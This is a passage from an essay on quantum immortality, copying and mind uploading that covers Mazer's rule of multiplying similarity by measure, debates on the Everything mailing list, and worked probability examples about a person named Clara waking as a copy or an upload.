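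Separating the questions explains how the experimenter can get two answers without contradicting quantum mechanics. It doesn't show that the experimenter should be indifferent to the branches without a survivor, just as knowing what home a child would have doesn't settle whether to have one. Carroll thinks people have good reason to care about those branches. Many of us are upset by the prospect of sudden oblivion, and one future self's good luck doesn't compensate another for dying. Wallace agrees that the experimenter should not expect certain survival, but admits to having no conclusive argument. O'Brien thinks the mortalists could prove their case only by assuming either a deeper fact about personal identity or an objective rule about what it is rational to value. Without one of these, there may be no fact of the matter.

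O'Brien still argues for immortalism by imagining a cheap form of fusion power that turns out to trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that spreads at the speed of light and kills without warning. According to the best physics, everyone should expect to die within five minutes, yet the reactors have been running for over twenty years. People are frightened at first, but as decades pass and nothing happens, most stop worrying and expect to survive. O'Brien takes this as a sign that immortalism is the easier view to live by. The support is weak because the story follows only the survivors. As O'Brien partly concedes, nobody is left to be reassured in almost all of the measure.

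Surviving might also be evidence for many worlds, though Papineau denies this. He argues that many worlds guarantees that somebody survives the experiment, but not that I will be that person, so my survival is no more likely than it would be in a single world. O'Brien compares this to the philosopher Roger White's argument about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could not exist if the constants of physics were slightly different. White argues that the existence of many other universes doesn't make it more likely that this one would permit life. If Papineau's argument is sound, White's seems to be too, and supporters of many worlds would have to give up a popular explanation of fine-tuning.

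Papineau's argument also depends on what "I" means. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that there are no facts about identity beyond the physical and psychological ones. On this view, "I am the survivor" is trivial after the experiment, because nobody else is there to say "I". David Lewis held that two people with identical histories existed all along, and that the branching only separates them. On his view, the survivor learns which of the two they always were. O'Brien thinks Papineau needs a view like Lewis's, but Carroll favours Parfit's view and Papineau has cited it approvingly.

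Unlike O'Brien's opponents, Mazer was not committed to relying on physical and psychological facts alone. The psychophysical laws he considered in 2009 would supply the kind of extra fact those opponents want to do without. These laws would give the experimenter's question a definite answer, though the answer might be that experience can end.

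## Copies, uploads and the SL4 discussions

Copying raises the opposite problem to quantum suicide, because the person has several possible successors rather than possibly none. Mazer discussed such cases on the Everything list. No SL4 post by Mazer has been found, so there is no known exchange on that list with Yudkowsky or other members.

### What to expect before the machine starts

People discussing copying often ask whether a copy is the same person as the original. Mazer instead asks how likely the original's next experience is to be the copy's, which allows answers between yes and no.

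In the water-tank analogy of June 2005, each molecule of water is an observer. When the tank for Clara's white-room moment empties into the blue and red tanks, some molecules go to blue and some to red, but none goes to both. Mazer added that any memories belong to the tank rather than to the molecules, so whatever arrives in the blue tank "remembers" the white room.

Papaioannou had argued that, from the inside, an earlier version of a person always has exactly one later version, even when an outsider sees one person become two. He thought this partly explained why reasoning as if observer-moments were drawn at random gives wrong answers. Mazer asked why having only one later version should matter, since each molecule has only one next tank and it still makes sense to draw a molecule at random and ask which tank it is in.

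The analogy makes molecules sound like souls that travel from body to body. Mazer didn't mean this literally, and in February 2004 he denied believing that God had used a random-number generator to put his soul in a body. But if nothing travels, it is harder to say what Clara would be right or wrong about when she expects blue, since somebody will wake up in each room.

She can still get a number from Mazer's rule of multiplying similarity by measure. The following case is inferred from that rule and uses invented numbers.

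Suppose Clara will have two successors. One is a biological copy that remembers nearly everything, with a similarity of 0.9 to her present moment and an absolute probability of 0.02. The other is an upload with some memories missing, with a similarity of 0.6 and an absolute probability of 0.01. Multiplying similarity by absolute probability gives 0.018 for the copy and 0.006 for the upload. Leaving all other moments aside, Clara should expect a 75 percent chance of waking as the copy and a 25 percent chance of waking as the upload. Similarity alone would give 60 and 40 percent, and absolute probability alone about 67 and 33 percent.

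The date and place of waking don't affect the probability. An upload that starts running in a thousand years is as likely to come next as one that starts tomorrow, if the two have the same similarity and measure.

A copy does not have to be exact, either. In June 2005, Norman Samish suggested on the list that talk of exact copies was fantasy, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids exact measurements at the quantum level. Marchal referred him to a paper in which Tegmark argued that the brain processes information as a classical machine does, so a copy could leave out the quantum details. Under Mazer's rule, small errors would matter little. If the biological copy's similarity fell from 0.9 to 0.8, Clara's chance of waking as that copy would drop only from 75 to about 73 percent.

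### Copies made later

If a copy gains measure from being copied again, as Mazer thought, later copying can affect what a person should expect now.

Suppose Clara's blue copy will enter a second machine and come out as ten people, while her red copy will not be copied again. Suppose also that each of the eleven resulting people has a measure of 0.01, and that each moment can follow only from the one before it. The blue moment must then have a measure of 0.10, the total for its ten successors, while the red moment must have a measure of 0.01. If blue and red are equally similar to the white-room moment, Clara should expect blue with a probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent.

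This result depends on giving all eleven people the same measure. If blue and red have 0.055 each, and blue's ten successors have 0.0055 each, the flows still balance and Clara's chance of waking in the blue room is 1/2. Both sets of numbers satisfy the equilibrium condition and the similarity rule, so Mazer needed another reason to prefer the set that makes blue more likely.

The 91 percent answer also oddly implies that Clara can improve her chances of waking up in the blue room by arranging for the second machine to make more copies of whoever wakes there. Mazer could defend this by pointing out, as he did to Standish, that there is no time at the level of the whole multiverse. A later event could then count for as much as an earlier one.

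Quantum branches, by contrast, divide the weight of the branch they split from. If "up" has a weight of 0.9 and the experimenter who sees it later splits into a thousand branches, those branches share the 0.9, so the chance of seeing "up" doesn't depend on what the experimenter plans to do afterwards. Mazer hoped to recover the appearance of a physical universe from the measure of observer-moments, so he would have to explain why a copying machine adds measure when quantum branching doesn't.

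### One upload on three computers

Suppose three computers run Clara's upload with identical inputs, so all three have the same experiences. If each run adds 0.01, the upload's measure rises to 0.03. Its product becomes 0.018, the same as the biological copy's, and Clara's chance of waking as the upload rises from 25 to 50 percent. If the three runs together have the same measure as one, her chance stays at 25 percent.

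Mazer's rule is compatible with both answers. The equations suggest that the extra computers make no difference, because similarity depends only on the descriptions of the two moments and the equations have no term for the number of computers. Mazer's view of later copying suggests that the extra computers do matter, because in that case more copies meant more measure. Perhaps copies count separately only once their experiences differ, but Mazer didn't say so.

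The universal prior, which Finney had suggested for absolute measure, supports the view that extra runs don't count, because running the upload on more computers doesn't change the length of the shortest program that describes its experience.

Papaioannou's doubts about absolute measure apply here too. He argued that if someone could tell the runs apart from the inside, they wouldn't be the same observer-moment. This is a good argument about what the upload can notice, but Clara is asking which experience will come next, and Papaioannou agreed that relative measure matters for that. If three computers give the upload more measure relative to the biological copy, they could change her expectation even on his view.

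Yudkowsky took up the same puzzle years later in *The Anthropic Trilemma*. If someone stops a conscious program, copies it and starts both copies, one to see red and the other green, it seems the program should expect a 50 percent chance of seeing each colour. Yudkowsky then asked whether two copies of the same program have twice as much experience as one or only the same experience, and raised the case of someone running redundantly on three processors.

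In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, a member of Everything used a bet to argue against counting copies. A mad scientist has imprisoned you in a computer simulation and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and a correct guess wins financial support for your family outside. Across the ten possible results, there are 91 copies of you where the die shows 0 and nine where it shows something else. Under the ASSA, the probability that the die landed on 0 is therefore 0.91.

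The author would still guess "no". The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer, and "no" wins the money in nine of the ten cases.

The bet shows that the number of copies can be a bad guide to what to do. It doesn't show that copies add no measure, because the money goes to the family, and each result has only one family. Suppose the scientist instead lets every copy look at the die. If the possible next moments are equally similar to the present one, Mazer's rule gives a 91 percent chance of seeing 0 if copies add measure, and 10 percent if they don't. Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle whether they do, because the die would land on 0 about a tenth of the time, but about 91 percent of all the copies would have seen a 0.

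### From a frozen brain to an upload

In July 2005, Papaioannou complained that the list had discussed the philosophy of copying, and some of its social effects, without asking how anyone would make the copies. Eugen Leitl replied that people had discussed this endlessly elsewhere. He thought the only relevant method was to preserve a brain at low temperature, slice it and build a numerical model from the slices. This would destroy the original and lose the last few hours of memories, which the brain would not yet have moved into long-term storage.

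Papaioannou thought the modelling would be extremely hard. Memory depends on which neurons connect and on the proteins at each synapse, the junction between two neurons. A modeller would need these details for about 100 billion neurons, and would also have to track how each neuron affects hundreds of others, which in turn affect hundreds more.

On 8 July, Mazer replied that a frozen brain should still contain the relevant proteins and neurotransmitters, at least if its neurons were alive when frozen. Some details might be unnecessary. For example, a living neuron keeps different concentrations of charged particles inside and outside its membrane, but anyone who knew how this works in a generic neuron could probably "restart" the process.

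Mazer's main hope was that neurons are not "overly idiosyncratic". Researchers could then write one general program for a neuron and adjust it to each cell's shape and chemistry. Simulating a brain would mostly require recording those measurements for every neuron and having a big enough computer. The simulation would also need signals from sense organs, simulated muscles to control, and organs that affect hormone levels.

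This is a reasonable answer to Papaioannou's worry about connections. If the program for a single neuron is right, the effects of neurons on one another follow from running all the copies of the program together. But the answer depends on knowing which measurements matter, and Mazer acknowledged that there might be some he hadn't thought of.

His reply addressed whether the simulation would be accurate, not whether it would be conscious. Marchal found the 2004 proposal very similar to the theories compatible with "comp", his name for the hypothesis that a person could survive with a suitable computer in place of a brain. But Mazer himself left the question to a future theory of consciousness.

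Clara's odds depend on whether the upload is conscious. If it isn't, it has no observer-moments, and she should expect to wake as the biological copy with 100 percent probability. Mazer had also suggested that consciousness comes in degrees and that less conscious moments carry less weight. If a dimly conscious upload had a measure of 0.005 instead of 0.01, her chance of waking as the biological copy would be about 86 percent.

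### Minds that forget and merge

In his answer to Standish about birth moments, Mazer reasoned that if no stream of consciousness ever ends and the measure of each moment stays constant, then no stream ever begins either. On this view, a copying machine can't create a new stream, so it must divide an existing one or draw on others.

In the original version of Clara's case, the white, blue and red moments each have a measure of 1/4. The white moment can pass on only 1/8 to each copy. The other 1/8 of each copy's measure would have to come from experiences that were not Clara's, even though both copies remember only her life.

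Mazer suggested that a dying person's experiences might become simpler and simpler, then grow more complex again as those of someone else, who remembers nothing of the earlier life. He accepted this possibility under the name "immortality with amnesia", and it was one of his answers to the puzzle of why someone would find themselves at an ordinary age if experience never ends.

Mazer also suggested that the "transhuman intelligences of the future" might sometimes wipe most of their memories to experience life at a human level. At the end of that life, its memories would rejoin those of the larger mind. He speculated that two transhuman minds might even need to replay a life in this way to merge.

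Merging is copying in reverse. If two minds, each with a measure of 0.1, become one, and nothing else leads to the merged mind, its measure is 0.2. Mergers could therefore offset copying, which divides measure.

Whether a dying person should expect to wake up as such a mind depends on what similarity means. The larger mind would contain all of the person's memories, so similarity would be high if it means how much of the earlier moment survives in the later one. But those memories might be a tiny part of everything the larger mind remembers. In that case, similarity would be close to zero if it means how much of their total content the two moments share, and the person would be likely to wake up as that mind only if the mind's measure were very high.
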